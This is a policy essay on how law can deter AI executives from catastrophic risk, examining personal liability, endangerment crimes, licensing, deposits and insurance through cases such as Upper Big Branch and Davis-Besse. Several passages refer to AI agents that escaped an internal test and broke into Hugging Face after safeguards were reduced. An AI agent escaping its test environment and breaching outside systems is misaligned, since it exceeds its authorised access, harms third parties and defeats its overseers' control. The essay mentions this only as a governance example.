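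Unlike Vaught, the executive in the running example breaks the rule deliberately when she skips the test, and NASA's system would not protect a pilot who did that. A law could therefore punish her while protecting an engineer who reports that an agent escaped because of a badly configured network. But the line between deliberate violations and mistakes would be hard to draw. When its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had chosen to reduce the safeguards for a test but had not chosen the attack. If reporting such an incident could put an executive in prison, her lawyers would want to review every report before the company sent it.

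Executives at risk of personal liability often control the reporting channel and, as Staley's case illustrates, can use their power to look for a whistleblower they fear.

### Who takes the job

Personal liability can also change who runs a company. In a 2021 article, S. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Meisner Nielsen found that an increase in the legal risk facing independent directors in India deterred people from serving on boards, particularly at companies with more legal and regulatory risk, which most need careful directors.

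In Britain the effect seems to be milder. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the PRA's evaluation identified a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence. AFME, a trade body for banks in Europe, reported that some firms hesitated to give senior jobs to people without directly relevant experience, because the hiring manager must be able to show that she took reasonable steps. For AI companies this might be partly good if it meant choosing safety staff with proven experience, but few people have such experience because the field is so new.

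The larger worry is that liability could change who runs these companies. If a law makes it dangerous to run a frontier developer, the people who think a catastrophe is likely may leave first, because they expect to be punished. The optimists, whom the threat affects least, would remain. The directors in the Indian study could easily sit on another board, whereas the founder of an AI company would give up far more by leaving. Such departures are therefore more likely among safety executives and outside directors than among founders.

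### A harm with no record

Bankers in the 1870s could learn from neighbors who had lost their houses, and factory managers today can read about fines imposed on nearby plants. AI executives have no comparable example of a peer who went to prison for causing a catastrophe.

Researchers would also struggle to tell whether a threat was working. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and a law that threatens executives with prison cuts it to half a percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 95.1 percent with the law and 90.4 percent without it. Such a decade would therefore be almost no evidence that the law worked, and opponents could cite it as proof that the law was unnecessary. Even a century without a catastrophe would be only about 1.7 times as likely with the law as without it.

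Researchers could count smaller breaches instead of catastrophes, as they count injuries at work, but progress against small harms can hide a lack of progress against large ones. At a refinery, the measures that prevent slips and hand injuries do little to prevent explosions. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker later examined BP's American refineries and found that the company had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

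## Can duties enforced before any harm replace punishment after it?

Duties enforced before any harm have to replace punishment in the case of extinction, because no court would remain to punish anyone. For smaller disasters, they make the threat against an executive more believable, since a prosecutor who can charge her with skipping a safety check doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe. But somebody has to discover the breach and act on it while everything still seems fine. Officials saw many warning signs at a coal mine in West Virginia and a nuclear reactor in Ohio but let both keep running. The mine later exploded, and the reactor came close to disaster.

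### Liability or safety rules

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares making people pay for accidents with making them follow safety rules. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

People usually know more about the risks they create than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of chopping down a tree in one's backyard. The owner knows better than any official whether it might hit the neighbor's garage, so it makes sense to let him decide and make him pay for any damage. An AI company also knows its own model better than a regulator does, but its advantage is smaller than the tree owner's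 because it often can't tell what a model is capable of until it has tested it. A government may also know things that the company doesn't, such as which steps in making a biological weapon defeat most amateurs.

For frontier AI, developers' limited ability to pay and their chance of escaping a lawsuit both strongly favor rules enforced before any harm. No developer could pay for the worst pandemics. Shavell's example of a harm that is hard to trace is lung cancer, which might come from a person's workplace, X-rays or natural causes. Tracing a pandemic to one company's model could be at least as hard.

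Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after an accident, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. This matters less for frontier AI, where there are only a few companies to inspect. A regulator with 500 employees at $300,000 each would cost $150 million a year, and would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.15 percentage points.

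#### Why using both usually beats either

In Shavell's model, each firm could cause an accident, with harm ranging from $10,000 to $100,000 depending on the firm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are distributed, so it has to set one standard of care for all firms. In his numerical example, the best single standard is to spend $86.12 on care, which is more than the safest firms need to spend (about $69) and less than the most dangerous ones should (about $92).

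Liability lets each firm match its care to its own risk. But a firm that might escape a lawsuit, or could not pay the full damages, takes too little care. The table shows how the best policy changes as liability gets weaker.

| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Better method, if only one | Best standard, if both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
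| $60,000 | 50% | Rules | $86.12 |

With both rules and liability in place, the regulator can set a lower standard, because the fear of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms beyond it. In the first row, the $70 standard affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, and all the others spend more than it requires. In the last row, the fear of a lawsuit would lead even the most dangerous firm to spend only about $80. No firm goes beyond the standard, so liability adds nothing to the rules.

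A computer failure that costs a few billion dollars might belong near the top of this table, since a rich developer could pay for it and the victims would know whom to sue. Extinction belongs below the bottom row, because no one would be left to sue. A legislature that relaxes its testing rules because developers are already liable may be making a sensible trade for the computer failure but a terrible one for extinction.

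Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the firms don't. In his example, if the harm from any accident will be $10,000 worse than the firms expect, the best standard alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If the harm will be $10,000 less than they expect, the regulator should set no standard. When a company considers a test unnecessary, government scientists with secret knowledge of weapons could likewise know that the harm would be worse than the company expects.

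### One chance in four

Suppose a new law makes it a crime for the executive to release her model without the biological-weapons test, and one in four violators is punished. She gains $20 million by releasing a month early, so to deter her, the penalty has to feel worse than losing $80 million. When the state waited for a catastrophe before acting, the penalty had to feel like losing $20 billion, 250 times as much. A court could collect $80 million from many of these executives, and a short prison sentence or an industry ban might well feel as bad as losing that much.

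Her calculation also no longer depends on whether she thinks the model is safe, because she knows whether she ran the test. It doesn't depend on whether the courts would survive a catastrophe either, since she would usually face trial in a year when nothing had gone wrong.

The required penalty now depends mostly on the chance of getting caught. The table gives the loss needed to deter her for the $20 million gain and for a gain of $290 million. A one percent rise in the share price is worth $290 million to someone with $29 billion in the company.

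| Chance of punishment | Gain of $20 million | Gain of $290 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $40 million | $580 million |
| 1 in 4 | $80 million | $1.16 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $400 million | $5.8 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $29 billion |

In the bottom right corner, the penalty would have to take her entire stake in the company. So a duty that nobody checks is little better than a threat of punishment after a disaster.

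Most executives will release more than one model, which makes punishment more likely for those who keep skipping the check. Someone who skips it four times, with a one in four chance of punishment each time, has a 68 percent chance of being punished at least once.

### Offenses that punish the risk itself

An endangerment offense covers any way of creating a serious risk, while a law against skipping one named test covers only that test.

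Britain already has something close to this for workplaces. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to avoid exposing their workers and the public to health and safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. Breaking this duty is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. In the early 1990s, prosecutors charged London's Science Museum for neglecting its rooftop cooling towers, which can spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that prosecutors only had to prove a possibility of danger, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria or even that the bacteria had been there. The defendant also has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, much as a company would under Slabe's proposal.

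Section 37 of the Act makes a director personally guilty of the company's offense if she consented to it, connived in it, or allowed it through neglect. She can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutors can charge her without charging the company, but they still have to prove that the company broke the law, according to *Identifying directors*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). If she is convicted, a court can also ban her from running companies, according to HSE's *Identifying the defendant*.

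Endangerment offenses suit harms that appear slowly. The law firm Weightmans' *Focus on… Section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work* describes a construction supervisor who disturbed asbestos board after clear instructions to leave it alone. Around 5,000 people a year die in Britain from diseases caused by asbestos, often many years after they breathed it in. An endangerment offense requires prosecutors to show only what the supervisor did that day, so they don't have to wait for a death and then show which of a worker's many jobs caused it.

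Directors of large companies seem to be at less risk of conviction under section 37 than its wording suggests. A 2012 article in the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that prosecutors had used it against middle managers who presented themselves as senior, and against well-meaning senior managers who had involved themselves in shop-floor safety. A chief executive who stays away from the details is harder to convict. According to the article, Irish law addresses this by presuming that a company's breach involved its directors or managers unless they prove otherwise. For an AI developer with a few dozen people between the chief executive and the testing team, that presumption could matter more than the length of the sentence.

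The law limits what counts as a risk. In 2008 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose three-year-old pupil had jumped from some steps and later died. The court said the risk had to be real, as opposed to fanciful or hypothetical. Lawyers for an AI company would argue that the risk it was accused of creating was not real in this sense.

#### Risks that have never materialized

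A Canadian court convicted a man of endangering the public because he gave blood to the Red Cross knowing that he had HIV, although screening caught the blood and nobody became infected. The Ontario Court of Appeal reasoned that even a slight risk is enough where the potential harm is catastrophic, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1993. This reasoning would suit AI well if its dangers were as well known as those of HIV in donated blood.

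Most American states have a crime of reckless endangerment. New York's basic version covers anyone who recklessly creates a substantial risk of serious injury to another person. Typical defendants have fired a gun toward a crowd or fled from the police at high speed. Courts easily recognize the danger because many people have died this way.

A new AI model has no such record, so a court would have to decide whether releasing it untested resembles conduct that has killed people before. The answer depends on how broadly the judge describes the act. Building a bridge from poor materials is a good comparison if the judge describes the act as careless work on a safety-critical system, but a bad one if the judge describes it as releasing software.

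American courts have also dismissed lawsuits over dangers that nobody has observed. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm gave no right to sue. That rule doesn't apply to prosecutors, but they have to prove a substantial risk beyond reasonable doubt. This would be very difficult when experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of a thousand. The courts' caution is reasonable, because otherwise anybody could halt a new technology by imagining a disaster.

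A legislature can remove the need to prove danger in each case by deciding in advance which acts are too dangerous. A prosecutor can convict a drunk driver by proving how much alcohol was in his blood, without proving that he was likely to hit anyone, even if the road was empty. Similarly, a law could make it an offense to release a model above a certain capability without a required test. Legislators would then debate how dangerous such models are once, so lawyers wouldn't have to argue it before every jury.

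#### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes an endangerment offense called postericide, which is intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction. Prosecution is possible because the offense does not require extinction to occur. McKinnon was writing mainly about climate change. She wants international criminal law to include postericide so that individual leaders of companies and governments could stand trial for it.

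This seems right as a statement of how wrong it is to gamble with everyone's life, and it removes the objection that nobody would survive to hold the trial. But it has the same weakness as a deterrent that general endangerment has, because a prosecutor would have to show that one company's decision was capable of causing extinction. A chief executive's public estimates of the risk would not prove that, because they concern AI in general. If only one offender in a thousand ever faced conviction, the penalty would again have to feel as bad as losing $20 billion.

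The International Criminal Court tries individuals, so it would be the natural place for such a case. But neither the United States nor China is a member, and most of the people the law would be meant to deter live in those two countries.

### Two American prosecutions

Prosecutors in the following two cases used offenses that did not require proof of harm. One prosecution followed 29 deaths and the other followed none.

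#### Upper Big Branch

Donald Blankenship was chairman and chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. On April 5, 2010, an explosion there killed 29 miners. Safety inspectors had found 549 violations at the mine in 2009, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *US v. Donald Blankenship* (Fourth Circuit, 2017). Many concerned poor ventilation and piles of combustible material, which contributed to the explosion.

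Blankenship received daily reports of the violations, and a senior safety official warned him about the risks. He told the man in charge of the mine that it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines" than to follow them. This is the comparison Becker described between the gain and the expected penalty, and given the fines Massey was paying, Blankenship was probably right about the cost.

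In December 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of Massey Energy, of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards. It acquitted him of misleading the authorities and investors about Massey's safety record. Prosecutors never charged him with causing the deaths in the 2010 explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine, so they did not have to show that any particular violation led to the explosion or that he should have foreseen it. The case against TEPCO's executives failed on those questions.

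The judge sentenced Blankenship to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the maximum for the offense. The charges about misleading investors carried much longer sentences, which supports Tsetis's complaint that executives risk more by misstating revenue than by endangering people. The investigation took more than five years and produced five convictions, according to the Justice Department's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. Blankenship later argued that prosecutors had withheld documents. They should have given him those documents under the department's own policies, according to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), but the conviction stood.

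On appeal, Blankenship's lawyers argued that he could not have broken the rules willfully unless he knew that his conduct would cause a violation and was unlawful. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, holding that reckless disregard for whether a decision would cause a violation was enough. On that reading, an AI executive who orders a release without caring whether her staff have finished the required tests could be guilty even if nobody told her the tests were unfinished.

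Blankenship's offense did not require an explosion, and the evidence was on his desk every morning in 2009. But prosecutors did not charge him until November 2014, more than four years after the explosion killed 29 people. If prosecutors likewise look for skipped AI tests only after a catastrophe, the penalty needed to deter an executive goes back to billions of dollars, whatever the statute allows.

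Inspections did not solve the problem either. Miners testified about organized efforts to obstruct the inspectors, according to the Justice Department. More inspections give a company like Massey more reason to hide violations, unless hiding them carries a heavier penalty than the violations themselves.

#### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked reactor operators about cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A broken nozzle could shoot out of the lid and let the coolant escape. Any operator that did not plan to inspect its nozzles by December 31 had to explain why it was safe to keep running its reactor.

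The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was operated by a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy, which wanted to wait for a shutdown it had already scheduled for early 2002. The subsidiary sent the NRC five letters claiming that its past inspections were good enough. The NRC let the plant run until February 15, about six and a half weeks past the deadline. This closely resembles the choice in the running example.

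When the plant finally shut down, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's lid. Leaking acid had eaten through 165 millimeters of carbon steel, leaving only 6.35 millimeters of stainless steel to protect the top of the vessel, Nuclear Engineering International reported. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, called the damage the most serious safety issue in the American nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

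Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors had a case because the operator had lied. Its letters described inspections of areas that engineers could not have inspected. David Geisen, a manager at the plant, had captioned photographs of the lid in a way that made past inspections look effective, although "mountains" of boric acid had made a proper inspection impossible. A jury can compare a caption with a photograph much more easily than it can judge seismic forecasts or the inner workings of an AI model. Justice Kusano had suggested a similar approach for Fukushima.

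The company avoided trial by agreeing to pay $28 million, which the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) described as a record for the nuclear industry. The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) explained that the sum reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection. That is far too little to deter a company unless it is certain to get caught. If the company expected a three-in-four chance of getting away with the lie, the penalty should have been more than four times the gain, or more than $112 million if the whole $28 million represented the gain.

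The individuals fared as follows:

- A jury convicted Geisen in 2007. He received four months of home confinement, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service, and during three years of probation he could not work for any company with an NRC license, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).
- A second jury convicted Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, as the Justice Department's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008) announced.
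- Rodney Cook, a contractor who stood trial with Geisen, won an acquittal.
- Another engineer and three other employees signed agreements that spared them a trial, according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Geisen* (2010).

None of the defendants ran the company. Their sentences were light, as one would expect when the harm did not happen. Geisen's punishment also came more than six years after the letters. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a delay of six and a half years would raise the penalty needed to deter the AI executive from $80 million to about $149 million. The investigation began only after workers found the hole. If the steel had held for another two years, the false letters might have gone unnoticed.

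### Taking the decision away from her

In the cases above, the law left the decision to the company and threatened to punish it afterward. A regulator can also try to prevent the act directly, and then it matters much less how an executive weighs a small chance of prison.

A license makes the release itself illegal until the regulator approves it. The Sanders and Casar bill would require such approval for advanced models. An executive could still release a model without a license, but launching a product to millions of people is much harder to hide than skipping a test, so the chance of detection would rise from perhaps 25% to nearly 100%. A penalty that is sure to be imposed would then deter her if it outweighed her $20 million gain.

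The license protects the public only if the regulator's test is good. An executive whose model has passed may also feel she has done enough. Shavell notes that under American law, meeting a regulator's requirements generally doesn't make companies immune from lawsuits. Lawmakers who create an AI license could keep that principle.

A stop order requires one company to halt one activity, and a regulator can issue it without proving that anyone committed a crime. Mistakenly delaying a company for a few weeks does much less harm than wrongly taking years of a person's life, so the regulator can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a jury needs. If a court backs the order and an executive defies it, the judge can jail her for contempt until she complies. She would then be weighing a product launch against a penalty that is immediate and almost certain.

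But officials have to be willing to issue the order. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported a critic's claim that the agency had drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, and that senior officials then overrode their own engineers and let the plant run. An NRC official replied that the December deadline had never been a legal requirement. Whichever account is fairer, the agency could easily have found the hole two months earlier but chose to trust the letters. Officials who shut down a plant unnecessarily face angry companies and customers. A regulator who delayed a popular AI model that turned out to be harmless would face the same anger, plus complaints that China was catching up.

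Evaluators who work inside the company can see things that regulators never see. How much they prevent depends on their powers. Some can only watch and report, which makes a breach more likely to be discovered but doesn't stop an executive from committing it. Others might hold a veto, for example if the company's systems would not release a model without the evaluator's approval. An executive who wanted to release the model anyway would need engineers to help her bypass the control, and each of them would be a witness.

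Having inspectors on site isn't enough. The GAO found that NRC inspectors at Davis-Besse knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognize their importance or fully pass on what they knew. Evaluators at an AI company would be looking for dangers that nobody has seen before, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

### What officials cannot see or foresee

Everything in this approach depends on officials, and there are good reasons to doubt them.

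#### Rules that fall behind

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, thinks a central government regulator is badly suited to frontier AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that many laws and proposals identify dangerous models by a fixed threshold, such as the computing power used in training. Many of these thresholds missed the "reasoning" models that developers made by adding large-scale reinforcement learning after the main training run, although these models were plainly among the most advanced. A fixed threshold also catches more small companies as the technology gets cheaper.

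This is a strong objection to detailed rules written into a statute. It is weaker against a duty on the company, and Ball prefers to regulate companies instead of individual models. He proposes that the government authorize private bodies to check developers against a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with its models.

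The weak point of Ball's plan is that it relies on protection from lawsuits to persuade developers to join. Developers fear lawsuits least over catastrophes, because they could not pay the damages and the victims might never trace the harm. The developers with the least reason to be careful would therefore also have the least reason to join. The protection is worth more to developers for smaller and more likely harms, but in Shavell's model, it is best to keep liability alongside the rules for those harms, and Ball's plan would give part of it up.

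California's SB 53 relies on a company's own knowledge by holding the company to the safety framework it publishes. This gives the company a reason to promise as little as possible, so an outsider has to judge whether the framework is good enough.

#### Breaches inside the laboratory

Regulators can see a public release, but much of the risk may come before it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, partly to build the next ones, without regulators knowing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so requiring a license to release products would not have stopped them.

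Assuming a one in four chance of punishment, which brings the required penalty down to $80 million, may therefore be too optimistic for internal breaches. At one in 100, the penalty has to feel as bad as losing $2 billion. The obvious remedy is to make a missing record an offense, so that an inspector who finds no test report needs no further proof. Aviation regulators require documentation at every stage of developing flight software, and Kierans and colleagues recommend this requirement as a model for AI because it lets outsiders audit the work.

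Companies can complete all the required paperwork and still ignore or hide a danger. A study of Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima found that companies and officials could overlook uncomfortable knowledge while complying with every formal procedure. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the paperwork was complete but some of it was false. Records make it easier to convict someone later, and an executive who wants to cheat has to recruit accomplices to falsify them, but regulators still have to check some of the tests themselves.

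#### Moving abroad

A developer that dislikes a country's duties might train its models somewhere else. Moving would be slow and costly, since most of its data centers, staff and investors are where it is now. A country can also apply its rules to anyone who sells there, as the European Union does with its AI Act. Those rules would not cover a model that a company trains and uses entirely abroad.

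Rivalry between states stands in the way of common safety rules, but punishment after harm also depends on cooperation between states. A prosecutor who wants to try a foreign executive after a disaster needs the executive's government to hand them over, and that government may have hosted the company. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability law stops at national borders while AI harms do not, so compensation across borders would need new international arrangements. Tran doubts that rival states will agree on them.

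#### Harms that no rule mentions

Tran mainly argues against relying on duties, because AI systems behave in ways that only appear when people use them, so even very good lists of risks will miss some harms. Tran thinks researchers have put too much effort into prevention and should focus more on who is responsible after harm occurs and how victims are compensated.

The Hugging Face breach supports the premise. A legislator listing forbidden outcomes the year before would hardly have thought of it, and a company that complied with every specific rule could still have let it happen.

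But a duty can be general. Britain's workplace law covers any real risk, including one that nobody listed, and it applies before anyone gets hurt. Courts can also demand precautions that are not yet customary. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The court ruled after a loss, but a regulator could make the same comparison for a cheap AI safety test before one. However, an executive can't be sure in advance what a general duty requires, so prosecutors would find it harder to send her to prison for breaking it than for skipping a test that the law names.

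Tran is also concerned mostly with compensating victims, and the case for liability is much stronger for that purpose. A duty does not compensate people hurt by a harm it failed to prevent. Liability is still useful as a deterrent when courts would survive the harm and no official foresaw it. The developer may be the only one in a position to suspect such a harm, and the prospect of paying for it gives the company a reason to investigate, if it could afford the damages.

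## Can money committed in advance do what later penalties cannot?

If a developer has to hand over money before it releases a model, the state can keep that money without waiting for a disaster or searching for the company's assets. The most promising version is a deposit that the developer loses if it releases a model without a safety certificate. Compulsory insurance and shared liability look weaker, partly because the richest developers can already pay more than insurers would cover. All these schemes put the company's money at stake, so they affect executives only indirectly.

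### Requiring people to be able to pay

People who could never pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares two remedies. A minimum asset requirement allows only people who own a certain amount to take up a dangerous activity. Compulsory insurance lets people who own less take it up if they buy enough cover to make up the difference.

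An asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would also take the least care. It doesn't make those who remain more careful, and it excludes some people whose activity would have been worth its risks, so the best requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the full harm.

Compulsory insurance can change behavior more than liability alone. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, so he has more reason to consider whether the activity is worthwhile. He also gains more from being careful if the insurer can see how careful he is. A precaution that lowers the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 without insurance and $500 in premiums with it.

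Insurance makes a person less careful if the insurer can't see what precautions he takes. Suppose he has $200,000. If he might owe $100,000, then $80,000 of cover reduces what he stands to lose from $100,000 to $20,000. If he might owe $1 million, he would lose everything with or without $500,000 of cover, but paying a $30,000 premium leaves him only $170,000 to lose.

Even that small change can matter. In another example, a precaution costs 2.49 and cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15 to 10 percent. A person with 50 takes it because it saves him 2.50 on average. If he first has to pay for insurance, he has less than 46.34 left, so the precaution saves him less than 2.32 and he no longer takes it. Under an asset requirement, he would still have taken it.

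Texas adopted a similar rule that required oil and gas drillers to post bonds against environmental damage. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6 percent of producers left the market immediately, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and that pollution fell sharply. The largest fifth of firms, which pumped most of the oil, produced as much as before. Frontier developers resemble those large firms, so such a rule might remove reckless small developers but change little about how frontier developers behave.

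An asset requirement for AI would also have to specify which assets count. Much of a developer's value is expected profit and skilled staff, which could both disappear after a catastrophe, whereas money in a separate account would still be there.

### A deposit that the developer loses on release

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, proposes that the leading developer place a large sum with an independent custodian, or in a separate legal entity that issues a catastrophe bond, before releasing its system. The developer would lose the money if it released the system without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong.

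Tan's equations describe a different rule. They multiply the deposit by the probability that the system is unsafe, so the developer loses the deposit only after a bad outcome. He also writes that the developer gets the money back only after a safe deployment, which fits the equations better.

The two rules require very different deposits. In the example from the discussion of competition, deploying costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each of two rivals 200. Under the equations, it then takes a deposit of 400 to prevent releases that would leave the two rivals worse off together. The developer loses the deposit only 20 percent of the time, so its expected loss is 80. If it always lost the deposit when it released without a certificate, 80 would be enough. Tan does not give that figure or the others in the last column of the table, which come from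 changing his equation to subtract the whole deposit.

| What the deposit has to achieve | Lost only if the system is unsafe | Lost for any uncertified release |
|---|---|---|
| Stop releases that the leader itself expects to lose by | 200 | 40 |
| Stop releases that the two rivals together expect to lose by | 400 | 80 |
| Make going second as good as going first when the prize is 500 | 1,950 | 390 |

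The deposit shrinks more when a disaster is less likely. If the chance is 1 percent and a disaster would cost each rival $100 billion, the deposit falls from $200 billion to $2 billion, which a leading developer could probably raise. A breach would also be easy to prove, because it only requires checking whether the certificate exists. The custodian already holds the money, so the company would have to sue to get it back.

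However, a developer with a certificate keeps its deposit and has as much reason as before to go first. If certification raised the chance of a safe system to 95 percent, two rivals would still rush for prizes between about 10.5 and 31.6, although together they would expect to lose. Without certification or a deposit, that range runs from 12.5 to 112.5. The improvement depends on how much safer certification makes the system, and Tan acknowledges that the scheme can't work until outsiders can audit the certificates.

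Like a release license, the deposit would not cover internal tests such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, unless legislators extended the rule to them.

A catastrophe bond would deter an AI developer less than an escrow account holding the developer's own cash. Investors normally put up the money for such a bond, earn a high yield and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers could sponsor these bonds to pass on their most extreme risks. But then the investors would lose the money, and the risk would affect the developer only through the yield it had to offer.

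### Can insurers make developers safer?

Insurers inspect their customers, charge the careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when these practices prevent more harm than the insurance encourages. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

He concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but is unlikely to unless governments require the right kind of cover. He expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, since customers' willingness to pay already gives the company a reason to be careful.

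Trout's case does not rest on developers being unable to pay. He estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. He expected insurance to help smaller start-ups pay, though, and counted Anthropic among them, but less than a year later Anthropic listed on the stock market at about $2 trillion.

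For companies that size, insurance has to work by correcting their judgment. Founders may be overconfident, and managers often leave before a rare accident happens. Developers also hesitate to pay for safety research that rivals can copy. An insurer includes some of the future loss in this year's premium, and one that covers the whole industry can pay for research that benefits all its customers.

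Trout sets demanding conditions for this:

- The law should make developers clearly and strictly liable. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping a company avoid proof of fault.
- One specialized insurer should cover the few major developers, and ideally they should own it together. Competing insurers may underprice the risk to win business.
- The cover should be large and should explicitly include catastrophes. Policies with limits of around $100 million that leave catastrophes out would miss the risks that matter most.
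- A developer should not be able to meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, because its money would then never really leave the company.

American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, comes close to this model. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium according to an engineering rating. Studies of pollution insurance also give Trout some support. They suggest insurance reduces large accidents such as oil spills, but sometimes makes companies more careless about frequent small releases.

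Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic. They think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI safety risks in a way that makes companies reduce them. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a reply. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers preparing to exclude some or all uses of AI from ordinary business policies because they find the risks too obscure to price. Reddy explains in a blog post that nuclear power was easier to insure because reactor designs changed little, physics limited how they could fail, and earlier incidents gave insurers data.

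Trout's own account of insurers' past failures is another reason for doubt. Insurers price risks fairly well when they know what they are uncertain about, but the September 11 attacks and the long Covid lockdowns caught them unprepared. They also struggle with harm that criminals cause on purpose. The biological-weapons test in the running example concerns that kind of harm, and an insurer might not know what a good test looks like.

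### Making rivals pay the rest

The US nuclear industry has another way of paying for accidents too large for one company. At first, insurers would not cover nuclear power plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy whatever insurance was available, and the government agreed to cover a further sum. Congress later phased out most of the government's part and made operators cover one another.

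Today a U.S. nuclear operator buys about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, about a sixth of what the Tokyo court said TEPCO's executives owed for Fukushima. The law caps the industry's liability at that total. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* recommends a similar framework for AI.

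In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman took the idea from the associations that pay claims when an American insurer fails.

Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion, the developer that caused it can pay $200 billion, and four others pay $200 billion each. If one developer skips a check and raises the chance of this disaster by one percentage point, each of the others expects to lose another $2 billion, so they have good reason to make it run the check. Friedman hopes they would agree on safety standards and audits, share safety tools and set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests exempting them from competition law so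 that they could cooperate.

Nuclear operators began inspecting one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The accident and the fear of stricter regulation probably explain this better than the pool, which no accident has been large enough to trigger. Davis-Besse belonged to the same pool, but neither its insurers nor its peers found the hole in its reactor lid before the plant shut down.

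AI developers would also find it harder to police each other, because they compete much more directly than power companies do and guard the information a rival would need to judge their safety. The formula Friedman suggests for dividing the bill may not help either. It would estimate riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so equally large developers would pay the same regardless of how much testing they did.

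In Tan's race, shared liability could backfire by giving each developer more reason to release first, unless developers can stop each other. Suppose the developer that goes first can pay at most 200, and its system causes damage for which courts award 300. If only that developer is liable, going first beats going second only when the prize exceeds 62.5. If the rival that held back must pay the remaining 100, it loses money by waiting, and the threshold falls to 37.5.

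Rivals would pay only after the disaster, and an AI catastrophe might destroy every developer's value at once. They would also owe nothing unless a court held someone liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that build on their models.

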